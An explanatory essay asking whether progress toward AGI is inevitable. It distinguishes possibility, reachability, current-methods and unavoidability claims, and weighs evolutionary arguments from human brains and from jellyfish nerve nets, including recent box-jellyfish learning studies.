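# Is progress toward AGI inevitable? What biological evolution does and does not show

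## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Many people believe AGI is inevitable, and some defend that belief by pointing to the history of life. More than half a billion years ago, the most advanced animals had nervous systems about as simple as a jellyfish's, and some of their descendants now have human brains. They argue that today's AI is at an early stage of a similar progression and will also develop into AGI.

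At the CogX Festival in 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari likened current AI to an amoeba that "could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years", and said organic evolution had needed hundreds of thousands of years (Fortune, 2023). The real figure is more than a billion years, which makes the contrast in speed even greater. But Harari said only that AI could develop this quickly, which is a weaker claim than inevitability.

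Opponents of the inevitability claim cite the same evolutionary history. Most lineages never produced anything like a human mind, including jellyfish, which still exist today. Opponents conclude that simple systems have no general tendency to turn into intelligent ones, and that today's AI need not become AGI.

Both sides have their facts right. Some simple animals had human descendants and most did not, so human intelligence can evolve from a simple nervous system but does not always do so. This doesn't settle whether AGI is inevitable, and much of the disagreement is about what each side means by "AGI" and "inevitable".

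### What counts as AGI, and whether it already exists

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Definitions have since multiplied, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires it to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

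In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which is the definition closest to the meaning used here. They divide human cognition into ten domains and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. On their scale, where 100 percent means AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are a poor yardstick because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is a fair complaint about the word "general", but it matters less for the evolutionary comparison, since evolution produced human intelligence, with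 whatever limits it has.

Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). He left the verdict to others but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in Reece, *Reaching AGI*, 2026). Brockman had once expected a single big moment but now thinks AGI came in bits and pieces, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to the technology site Android Authority. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived."

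The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. No generally accepted test exists, and a system's score on a single benchmark can depend heavily on the setup. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent on it in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, warns that even a top score would not prove AGI.

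Researchers who have thought about the term for decades still disagree about it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, 2026) reports the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the entire internet first. Goertzel has used Astra and finds it fast but lacking a creative spark. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Tim Dettmers for the opposite extreme, that no one will ever reach AGI.

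Part of the difficulty is that AI abilities develop unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* expects AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, rather than to progress in a line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. If AGI must cover the whole range of cognitive tasks, one serious weakness is enough to disqualify such a system. Astra has not been shown to meet that definition, although by Agüera y Arcas's definition AGI was achieved years ago.

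### Four claims inside one word

People who call AGI inevitable may be making any of four claims, or several at once:

- The possibility claim: a machine with general intelligence can exist, and people could in principle build one.
- The reachability claim: human research will find out how to build one if it continues.
- The current-methods claim: improving today's kind of AI system is enough to get there.
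- The unavoidability claim: AGI will come whatever people decide.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, a neuroscientist may be sure that AGI is possible, because the brain is a physical machine and another machine could do what it does. The same neuroscientist may still think AGI is unreachable, believing that the brain's workings are too complicated for people ever to understand.

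Someone else may expect research to produce AGI eventually but doubt that the present kind of system will get there. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that if AGI needs deep new ideas about what intelligence is, the money pouring into AI is going to the wrong kind of work, because many of the new researchers are scaling up, applying and varying existing ideas.

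A person can also believe that today's methods would work but deny that anyone has to use them. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) comes close to this position, though it is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning machines far more capable than humans, rather than AGI. Borretti finds it reasonable to think that people can build machines that do the brain's work better, faster and cheaper. HeSays the leading companies are working toward such machines now, and argues that governments can and should stop those companies.

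Of the four claims, reachability implies possibility, and unavoidability implies both, but unavoidability does not imply the current-methods claim. Someone might think that rivalry between companies and countries will keep research going until it produces AGI, however many new inventions that takes. If today's systems stopped improving, that person would expect AGI later but still think it unavoidable.

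If Brockman is right about Astra, then AGI is possible, research has reached it, and today's methods were enough. That would not show that AGI was inevitable, because people may have been able to choose not to build it.

### Inevitable by when?

The unavoidability claim is also unfinished until it carries a date. Borretti's complaint about "inevitable" is that the word covers the entire future of humanity, and over that long a stretch almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of thermodynamics. The essay's remedy is to write "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone can then assert that AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable, and other people have something definite to dispute. (Borretti thinks both statements false.)

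The claim gets weaker as n grows. Anything 10-inevitable is also 100-inevitable, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose, for illustration, that in every year without AGI there is a 1 percent chance that it arrives. The chance that it arrives is then a little under 10 percent within ten years, 63 percent within a century, and more than 99 percent within five centuries. AGI would be roughly 500-inevitable but still unlikely in the coming decade.

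The idea that almost anything happens eventually assumes that its yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly. If the chance started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of the event ever happening would stay below 2 percent. A lasting and increasingly effective ban could lower the odds of AGI in this way. The claim that AGI will come eventually therefore needs its own argument, and Borretti perhaps accepts it too easily.

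Borretti mainly objects to the step from "eventually" to "now". People argue that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and conclude that we might as well build superintelligent AI today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that, since everyone dies someday, one may as well die today. A forecast about the distant future carries no information about this decade, and even a correct forecast is not a reason to bring the outcome about. People alive now have some control over what companies build this year, though none over the world a million years away.

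A predicted date is also not much use without a definition. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Forecasts have since become much earlier. By early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put AGI at about 2033, though by a lower bar than many definitions set. Wording still matters. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

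### Some terms from biology

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that reproduce better become more common. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, calls this observation almost tautological. Natural selection has no foresight and no goal. It favors a slightly larger brain only if that brain helps its owner survive and breed under present conditions, regardless of what larger brains might make possible a million years later.

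The last common ancestor of two living groups is the most recent organism from which both descend. For humans and jellyfish, this was an animal that lived well over half a billion years ago and was neither a human nor a jellyfish. Both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since then. Humans did not descend from jellyfish, just as people do not descend from their cousins. "Jellyfish became humans" is therefore shorthand for saying that an animal perhaps as simple as a jellyfish had both humans and jellyfish among its descendants.

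An evolutionary outcome is contingent if it depends on chance events. The stock example is the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, wiped out every dinosaur except the birds, and left room for mammals to spread. If it had missed, there might have been no primates and no people. If human intelligence depended on a series of such accidents, then its appearing once is poor evidence about what simple nervous systems usually evolve into.

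Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Kulveit, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of sharks and dolphins, which have very similar bodies even though their distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles, had similar bodies too. When several lineages separately evolve the same design, it probably does not depend on one lucky accident. People who think intelligence was likely to evolve therefore look for convergence in its history, while those who think it was a fluke look for contingency, meaning dependence on chance events.

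### What makes an analogy strong

The jellyfish comparison is an argument by analogy, whichever side uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are similar in some further respect. The support comes in degrees, and the conclusion generally does not follow with certainty. An analogy can therefore give us reason to think AGI is more likely, but it cannot by itself prove that AGI is inevitable.

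The strength of an analogy depends on what the two cases have in common. *Arguments VIII*, a textbook chapter on analogies, sets three conditions: there must be enough similarities, they must be relevant to the conclusion, and the arguer must not overlook or suppress relevant differences. Relevance is the hard condition, because an analogy that predicts how something will develop requires the two cases to share the features that produced the outcome.

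For example, one could correctly infer from a shark's body that a dolphin is streamlined, because both animals swim fast and the resistance of water shaped both. One might also infer that a dolphin has gills, but that would be wrong, because sharks inherited their gills from other fish, while dolphins descend from land mammals and breathe air. The two animals are equally alike in both inferences, but they share the cause of the trait only in the first.

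Human brains are the product of variation and selection, in particular environments, over hundreds of millions of years. Early animals started simple, as today's AI did, but so did the ancestors of jellyfish, so a simple start doesn't explain human brains. Anyone who argues from human brains to AGI has to identify something in AI research that plays the same role as variation and selection. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes a route to AGI in which engineers take over evolution's role by writing the learning program themselves. That difference weakens the argument from human brains. It weakens the opposing argument, that AI could stay simple as jellyfish did, at least as much, because AI companies employ large numbers of people to make their systems more capable and nobody was trying to make jellyfish clever.

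## The argument that evolution shows general intelligence can be built

Optimists can treat the human brain as an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because one instance of it exists. This argument doesn't require AI research to resemble evolution. One black swan proves that swans can be black, however many are white, and in the same way, the many lineages that never became intelligent don't count against the argument.

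It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A blind physical process, evolution by natural selection, produced general intelligence in humans.
2. Nothing non-physical went into it.
3. Engineers have foresight and can copy existing designs, so they can make whatever a blind process can make.
4. Therefore engineers can make general intelligence.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that foresight works faster than blind selection is about as old as AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested building a machine that learns as a child does and then educating it. The builders would have to try several machines and keep the better ones, which Turing compared to evolution. But he hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, while mutations are random.

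The roboticist Moravec (1976) argued from evolution that AI is feasible in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Moravec reasoned that if a device is too difficult for human technology to design, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature, so if something evolved, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and Moravec thought that intelligent animals should likewise give us "great confidence" about AI.

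Moravec also believed that intelligence had evolved more than once. He thought that vertebrates and octopuses both descend from a hydra-like animal with a primitive nerve net, and that octopuses developed their large brains and eyes independently. Hydras are related to jellyfish, so this is an early form of the jellyfish argument.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave a more careful version with two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if it did, we can produce AI before long. Here "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops people from using their ability to build it, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention.

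A critic might say that evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, and the critic must now openly deny the first.

Defenders today often say that evolution's success sets an upper bound on how hard it is to create general intelligence, and that evolution succeeded without understanding anything. The human brain also runs on roughly 20 watts, so a general intelligence need not use much power once it exists, though discovering one could still take a lot of resources.

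### Did anything non-physical go into the brain?

The evidence that human intelligence evolved is overwhelming. People are less willing to accept that the process was entirely physical. Masley complains that many who say they believe in unguided evolution still talk as if "real" understanding or creativity were something more than physical parts interacting.

Masley has two arguments against them. The first comes from physics. Physicists are fairly sure that they know every particle and force that affects our lives, including our brains, and they have good evidence that only physical things affect physical things. If a non-physical mind acted on a neuron, energy or momentum would appear without a physical source.

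The argument from conservation laws is not quite conclusive, because those laws hold only for systems that nothing outside acts on. A dualist, who thinks that the mind is not physical, can reply that citing them assumes that nothing non-physical acts on the brain, which is the point in dispute. The dualist still has to explain why nobody has ever detected a non-physical influence on the brain.

Masley's other argument is about natural selection, and it is harder to rebut. If brains use some non-physical ingredient, selection could have built brains around it only if it affected which animals survived and bred, and if DNA came to encode how to use it. The ingredient would need large and reliable effects on living things, yet it would also have to have gone undetected in every physics experiment. A dualist could reply that it acts only inside living brains, where physicists have made few precise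 measurements. Nothing rules that out completely, but there is no good evidence for it.

Chalmers reaches a similar view, although he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for the strong form that the objection requires, in which something non-physical substantially changes what the brain does. He adds that the matter isn't entirely settled while we know so little about the brain.

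Some scientists look beyond physical explanations. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, reportedly believes that biological phenomena originate in a Platonic realm, as mathematical truths are sometimes supposed to. In *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, the evolutionary biologist Coyne (2026) rejects this as quasi-mystical and says it is unclear how such a realm would work.

According to McCormick's LIFE magazine profile *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, Levin believes that minds inhabit everything from the cells in our bodies to the algorithms in our computers. Even if he is right, that wouldn't help someone argue that AGI can't be built. An argument against AGI based on a non-physical ingredient has to show both that brains have it and that machines can't have it.

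If the brain is physical, the argument that general intelligence can be built depends little on evolution. A brain that aliens had designed and assembled from ordinary matter would prove just as well that general intelligence is possible. Evolution does add some evidence about how difficult intelligence is to produce, because it produced intelligence without anyone understanding it.

### Could the brain do something that computers cannot?

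A physical brain might still do something that no computer can do. In 1961, the philosopher J.R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue for this. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought a person could see that the statement is true, and concluded that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The usual reply is that the person first has to know that the system is consistent, and people generally don't know this for a complicated system.

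The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. David Chalmers thinks that all of these objections fail, but he adds that even if they succeed, an artificial intelligence need not be a conventional computer. If neurons use an unusual quantum process, engineers could in principle build hardware that uses it too.

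Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, so if Penrose is right, the current-methods claim is false, though the possibility claim can still be true. Dreyfus's view does not imply that the current-methods claim is false, because he allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as a network of simple connected units does. Today's language models are networks of that general kind.

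John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a machine could copy all of a person's behavior and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behavior. The definition of AGI used here avoids it in much the same way, because it depends on which cognitive tasks a system can do, not on what, if anything, the system experiences.

The same distinction applies to newer arguments that only living things can be conscious. The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) divides them into two claims, that some biological property can't exist in standard AI systems and that this property is necessary for consciousness. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes metabolism as the property, while Anil Seth proposes autopoiesis, in which a system continuously regenerates its own material parts. Seth's *The Mythology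 Of Conscious AI* (2026) argues more broadly that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation.

Even if Seth is right about consciousness, AGI could still be possible. Someone who argues that it is impossible would also have to claim that some cognitive tasks require consciousness. That claim becomes harder to defend as machines do more of those tasks, assuming the machines are not conscious.

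### Can engineers do whatever evolution did?

The premise about engineers is much easier to doubt. Moravec supports it by comparing human culture with biological evolution. Both involve trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines. People can also predict the outcome of simple situations before trying them, and they exchange ideas on a massive scale, so technology develops far faster than biological evolution proceeds.

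Moravec also explains how either process can find a complicated design. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Suppose a device has 12 parts, with 10 options for each. Testing every combination would take 10¹² trials, or a trillion. A designer who instead perfects four subassemblies of three parts each needs only 4 × 10³ trials, or 4,000, plus some more to fit the subassemblies together. The designer can finish this smaller search in a lifetime, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best of the trillion designs.

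According to Moravec, evolution took the same shortcut of working in stages, building proteins into cells and cells into organs. Engineers therefore have no advantage over evolution in this respect, but working in stages makes it less mysterious that a process without any intelligence could produce a brain.

Engineers have matched or surpassed evolution at flight and sonar, but they remain far behind it at growing a body from a single cell, healing wounds and fighting off infections. Animals do all of these things, so by Moravec's reasoning none of them should be impossibly difficult to engineer, but they are not yet within reach.

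In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) say that two assumptions are needed to infer from evolution that engineers can build general intelligence. The first is that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, which roughly means that it also develops on most planets with life. Our own existence doesn't establish this, because beings who evolved by an extraordinary fluke would also find that they had evolved. The second is that what was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.

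Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about engineers needs support from evidence other than evolution. They add that anyone optimistic enough does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would already expect engineers to solve even a problem that was extremely hard for evolution. The argument should therefore mainly persuade people who trust engineers to solve moderately difficult problems but not arbitrarily difficult ones.

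The AI pioneer John McCarthy raised a related doubt as soon as Moravec's argument appeared. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he warned that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. Yet McCarthy thought the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Both men assumed that AGI was possible, but they disagreed about whether the field mainly lacked computing power or ideas.

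McCarthy also criticized Moravec for seeming to favor neural networks because animals have them, objecting that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Engineers may have options that evolution never had. AI researchers did end up using neural networks, but mainly because the networks performed well. Animal brains were a useful hint, but nobody in 1976 could have worked out from that hint which artificial network to build or how to train it.

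Unlike evolution, engineers have a working brain to copy. Chalmers bases a separate argument on this. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behavior, and that a simulation that behaves like a human would count as AI. Engineers would not have to discover the principles of intelligence, only how the brain's small components behave and connect.

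This supports the reachability claim better than evolution does. If the search for a theory of intelligence fails, researchers can fall back on measuring the brain in ever finer detail. But measuring and simulating the brain would be enormously demanding. Chalmers had the sense that most neuroscientists found the futurist Ray Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation, which pointed to human-level AI by 2030, too optimistic.

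### What an observer of the first nerve nets could have predicted

According to the optimistic jellyfish argument, someone observing the first nerve nets, in animals that did little more than move and feed, would have seen nothing to suggest that some of those animals' descendants would do mathematics. An observer who concluded that animals never would do mathematics would have been wrong. People who take the mistakes of present AI as proof of a permanent limit could be wrong in the same way.

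In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) draws what he calls a loose parallel between machines and animals. Industrial machinery without computers behaves about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and the best robots of 1991 were like the simpler invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible.

The argument works as a reply to pessimists, because a system's weakness today does not show that its successors will be weak. But an observer who couldn't foresee mathematics also couldn't have ruled out that nerve nets would stay nerve nets, as they largely did in jellyfish. A lack of evidence for a ceiling therefore does not show that there is no ceiling.

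The observer would have been wrong to predict that no descendant of this animal would ever do mathematics, but so far right to predict that no nerve net like this one would. The animals that learned mathematics did it with large centralized brains, a very different design. If AI follows the same pattern, AGI would descend from today's systems without closely resembling them, so the reachability claim could be true while the current-methods claim is false.

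AI has not developed abilities in the order that animals did. Moravec noted in 1976 that an MIT program called Mathlab already did algebra and calculus better, in many ways, than most people experienced in those fields. The most disappointing results were in seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which people find effortless. Computers did calculus well before they could see well, although animals could see hundreds of millions of years before anyone did calculus. So it's hard to say what it would mean for AI to be "at the jellyfish stage", and even harder to infer which stage comes next.

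### Possible does not mean soon

In the 1976 paper, Moravec estimated that computers were up to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as vision. Beyond arguing that human-level machines were possible, he thought the gap could be closed in ten years and that human equivalence might follow by the next decade.

The history of flight gives some support to this kind of forecast. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an imagined debate between an optimist and a skeptic about whether people could have predicted the airplane from the date when engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. The skeptic objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so human designers might also need a very long time. The historical data favored the optimist, because the remaining details didn't take long to work out once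 engines were powerful enough.

The equivalent forecast for AI failed. Computers became a million times faster than the ones Moravec was using, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. By 2010, Chalmers had concluded that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Flight and AI may differ in how much remains to be discovered once the power is available, and we can't tell in advance from the existence of birds and brains.

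Chalmers used nearly the same evolutionary premises as Moravec but reached very different dates. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. Moravec's prediction was clearly too early, and if Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra is already AGI, Chalmers's was too late. Their dates came from their views about computers and AI research, not from the premises about evolution, since they shared those.

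Knowing that something can exist also does not provide a design for it. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. The sun shows that fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but researchers have spent decades trying to build a practical fusion power station. Someone who is certain that AGI is feasible could reasonably expect it in five years or in 50, depending on how many ideas they think are missing.

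By itself, the existence proof establishes the possibility claim about as firmly as anyone can without building the machine. It gives limited support to the reachability claim, which also depends on how good people are at research. It leaves the current-methods claim open because neither evolution nor the brain used today's methods.

The argument from evolution cannot show that AGI is unavoidable. Chalmers explicitly counts deliberate prevention among the "defeaters" that would block his conclusion, so his claim that there will be AI applies only if nobody successfully prevents it.

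## The argument that evolution was never heading toward intelligence

People who doubt that AGI is coming can point to other descendants of the same early animals that optimists cite. Some of the first animals with nerve nets were ancestors of humans, but the only living descendants of others are jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. These have had as long as we have to become intelligent, and none has come close.

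A pessimist could set out the argument like this:

1. Natural selection has no goal, so it never aimed at intelligence.
2. Many lineages began with simple nervous systems, and after more than half a billion years almost none has anything like human intelligence.
3. So a simple system that works well and keeps improving has no general tendency to become a general intelligence.
4. Today's AI is a system of this kind.
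5. Its progress so far therefore gives us no reason to expect AGI.

A pessimist can accept that AGI is possible, since human brains show that general intelligence can exist, but still dispute the step from "AI is at an early stage" to "AGI is a later stage".

Both sides accept the first premise, that nothing guided evolution. Masley uses it to argue that minds are physical, which supports the optimists. Pessimists add that an unguided process was not heading toward humans. Nerve cells use energy, and an animal whose extra nerve cells don't help it enough to make up for that energy will tend to leave fewer offspring than its rivals. Selection can therefore keep a nervous system small indefinitely while improving the animal in other ways.

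### How long jellyfish have had

Jellyfish, corals and sea anemones are cnidarians. Humans are bilaterians, a group of animals with a left and a right side that also includes insects, worms and fish. Biologists use a molecular clock to estimate when the two groups split. They measure the genetic differences between living species and use fossils of known age to work out how quickly such differences build up. They also need an upper limit on each group's age, which they often take from rocks that should have preserved its fossils but contain none.

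Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, took their age limits from two Chinese fossil beds, the Lantian and the Weng'an, which are about 602 and 587 million years old and have yielded no definite animals. Using these limits, they estimated that the lineages leading to jellyfish and humans split between about 591 and 569 million years ago.

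A newer study, *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026), gives much earlier dates. The researchers examined a fossil bed in Mongolia that formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals were certainly alive. It has several of the same microfossils as the Weng'an bed, similarly preserved, and it contains no definite animals either. Animals could therefore have been alive when the Weng'an bed formed without leaving any trace there. When the researchers used limits from older rocks, their central estimates put the split between about 745 and 667 million years ago.

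Their objection to the Weng'an bed is good, but their own dates also depend on which rocks they choose. Who is right doesn't matter much for the pessimist's argument, because even on the youngest dates, jellyfish have been evolving separately from us for almost 570 million years.

Jellyfish have also changed a great deal in that time. The oldest cnidarian fossil that Carlisle and colleagues rely on is about 561 million years old and had a tough outer casing, unlike any drifting jellyfish today. *A crown-group cnidarian from the Ediacaran of Charnwood Forest, UK* concludes that the adult anatomy of stalked jellyfish, a living group, probably evolved later than the original form of the jellyfish branch. So "jellyfish are still jellyfish" is true only in the sense that they never became something like us.

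### What a jellyfish can do with a few thousand nerve cells

A nerve net is a mesh of nerve cells spread through the body, with no central brain. Cnidarian nervous systems are radially symmetric, arranged around a center like the spokes of a wheel. Stöckl, Petie and Nilsson (2011), in *Setting the Pace*, studied one of the most elaborate, that of the Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*. The jellyfish is about a centimeter across and hunts tiny crustaceans called copepods among mangrove roots.

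The box jellyfish has four small knobs called rhopalia hanging from its bell, each with six eyes and about 1,000 nerve cells. A human brain has more than 20 million times as many nerve cells as all four rhopalia together. Yet some of the 24 eyes form images, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), and four of them look up through the water's surface so the animal can navigate by the mangrove canopy.

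*Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how the animal steers. Each rhopalium turns what its eyes detect into motor signals, which travel along a ring-shaped nerve to the muscles of the bell. When an obstacle appears, the bell pulses faster, but the side facing the obstacle contracts late. The opening under the bell also bulges toward the obstacle, so the next pulse pushes the animal away from it. Steering this way does not require a central brain.

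Until recently, most biologists thought jellyfish could learn only in the simplest ways, such as getting used to a constant touch. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a 2021 review, found only one report of a cnidarian learning to associate two events. In it, a sea anemone learned to contract its tentacles in response to a light that predicted an electric shock, but later experiments did not replicate the result.

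In 2023, a team led by Jan Bielecki of Kiel University and Anders Garm of the University of Copenhagen reported that box jellyfish can learn by association. In the wild, these animals judge a root's distance by how dark it looks against the water. That works badly in murky water, where nearby roots look as pale as distant ones. The team wanted to know whether jellyfish could learn that a pale object might be close.

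Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes an experiment in which researchers put 12 jellyfish into a round tank with gray and white stripes on its wall and filmed them for about seven minutes. At first the animals seemed to treat the gray stripes as distant roots, and they swam into the wall an average of 1.8 times a minute. By the last couple of minutes they were hitting it 0.78 times a minute, and their average distance from it had grown from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimeters.

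Tiredness might also make a jellyfish bump into things less, but it can't explain the results of a second experiment. The researchers removed rhopalia from jellyfish and showed them pale gray bars on a screen, while an electrode delivered a weak pulse that imitated a collision. The rhopalia had not responded to such bars before training, but afterward they produced the kind of signal that makes a jellyfish swim away. Five training sessions were enough, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*. When the researchers gave the bars and pulses without pairing them, the response did not increase.

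The evidence is good but not conclusive. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he wanted the result to be true but was cautious because the team tested few animals and the animals' performance varied. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the journal that published the study, accepts that box jellyfish can learn to avoid bumps and notes that nobody had convincingly shown this type of learning in cnidarians before. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn't Even Require a Brain* reports that several outside scientists were not surprised.

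Optimists about AGI can take some encouragement from the study, because many experts underestimated what a small network of nerve cells could do. But it may help the pessimists more. Garm thinks that advanced learning may have been among the main benefits of nervous systems from the beginning. Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, whose research hints at similar learning in sea anemones, suggests that the common ancestor of cnidarians could perhaps learn too. If the ancestor we share with jellyfish could also learn from its mistakes, then both lineages started with that ability, but only one produced animals that can do mathematics. Engineers also train today's AI by having it learn from mistakes, and on this view, that kind of learning is weak evidence that a system is heading toward general intelligence.

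Alternatively, learning may have evolved more than once. The biologist Nagayasu Nakanishi told Science News that researchers could test this by comparing the mechanisms of learning in different animals, since very similar mechanisms would suggest a common origin. If the mechanisms turn out to be very different, nervous systems have acquired learning repeatedly, and the optimists would have a better case that at least this ingredient of intelligence evolves easily. Garm's team has been trying to identify the cells that do the learning, a first step toward such a comparison.

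### The ladder mistake

Much talk of AI passing through "stages" relies on a picture of evolution as a ladder, with jellyfish below fish, fish below mammals and humans at the top. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls this picture thoroughly unscientific. He prefers a diagram by David Hillis of the University of Texas, which puts the earliest life at the center of a disk and all living species around the rim. Humans are on the rim beside cockroaches, clams, ferns and bacteria, all equally far from the center, which illustrates Kelly's point that "every species alive today is equally evolved."

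All living species are "equally evolved" in the sense that they have equally long evolutionary histories, but they aren't equally capable. Humans can solve far more kinds of problems than clams can.

Kelly argues that there is no ladder of intelligence either. If intelligence were a single quantity, we should be able to rank parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by it, but nobody has a scientific way to do this. Each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond most people, but it is poor at much else. Kelly thinks AI will also be a collection of very different minds, better than us in some ways and worse in others.

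He is right that minds don't form a single line, but some comparisons are still possible. If one mind is at least as good as another at every task, and better at some, it is reasonable to call it more capable, even if a third mind, such as a squirrel's, can't be ranked between them. The definition of AGI used here works similarly, so we can ask whether an AI system meets it without ranking that system against any animal.

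Kelly also objects that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, because every design involves trade-offs. This might rule out a machine that is the best at everything, but AGI only has to match humans, who aren't the best at everything either. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly that the trade-offs constraining human cognition need not limit artificial minds. For instance, a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while a data center can be as large as its owners can afford.

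Biologists find some of the evolutionary language in AI debates exasperating. In Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026), the biologist PZ Myers describes AI advocates he came across online using evolutionary concepts in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Harari's remark that the AI amoeba could become a T. rex shows how easily people treat evolution as a ladder. Living amoebas are distant cousins of the dinosaurs, and no amoeba was ever on its way to becoming one. The remark still works as a claim about how fast AI might change, but not about where AI is going, because listeners think of the T. rex only from already knowing how one branch of evolution turned out.

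Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael* (1992) makes fun of this habit. In one scene, set half a billion years ago, an anthropologist asks a jellyfish for its people's creation myth. Offended, the jellyfish replies that its people have no myths, only an account based on observation, logic and the scientific method. It describes the birth of the universe and the solar system, then microorganisms, then slimes, algae and polyps, and proudly concludes, "but finally jellyfish appeared!"

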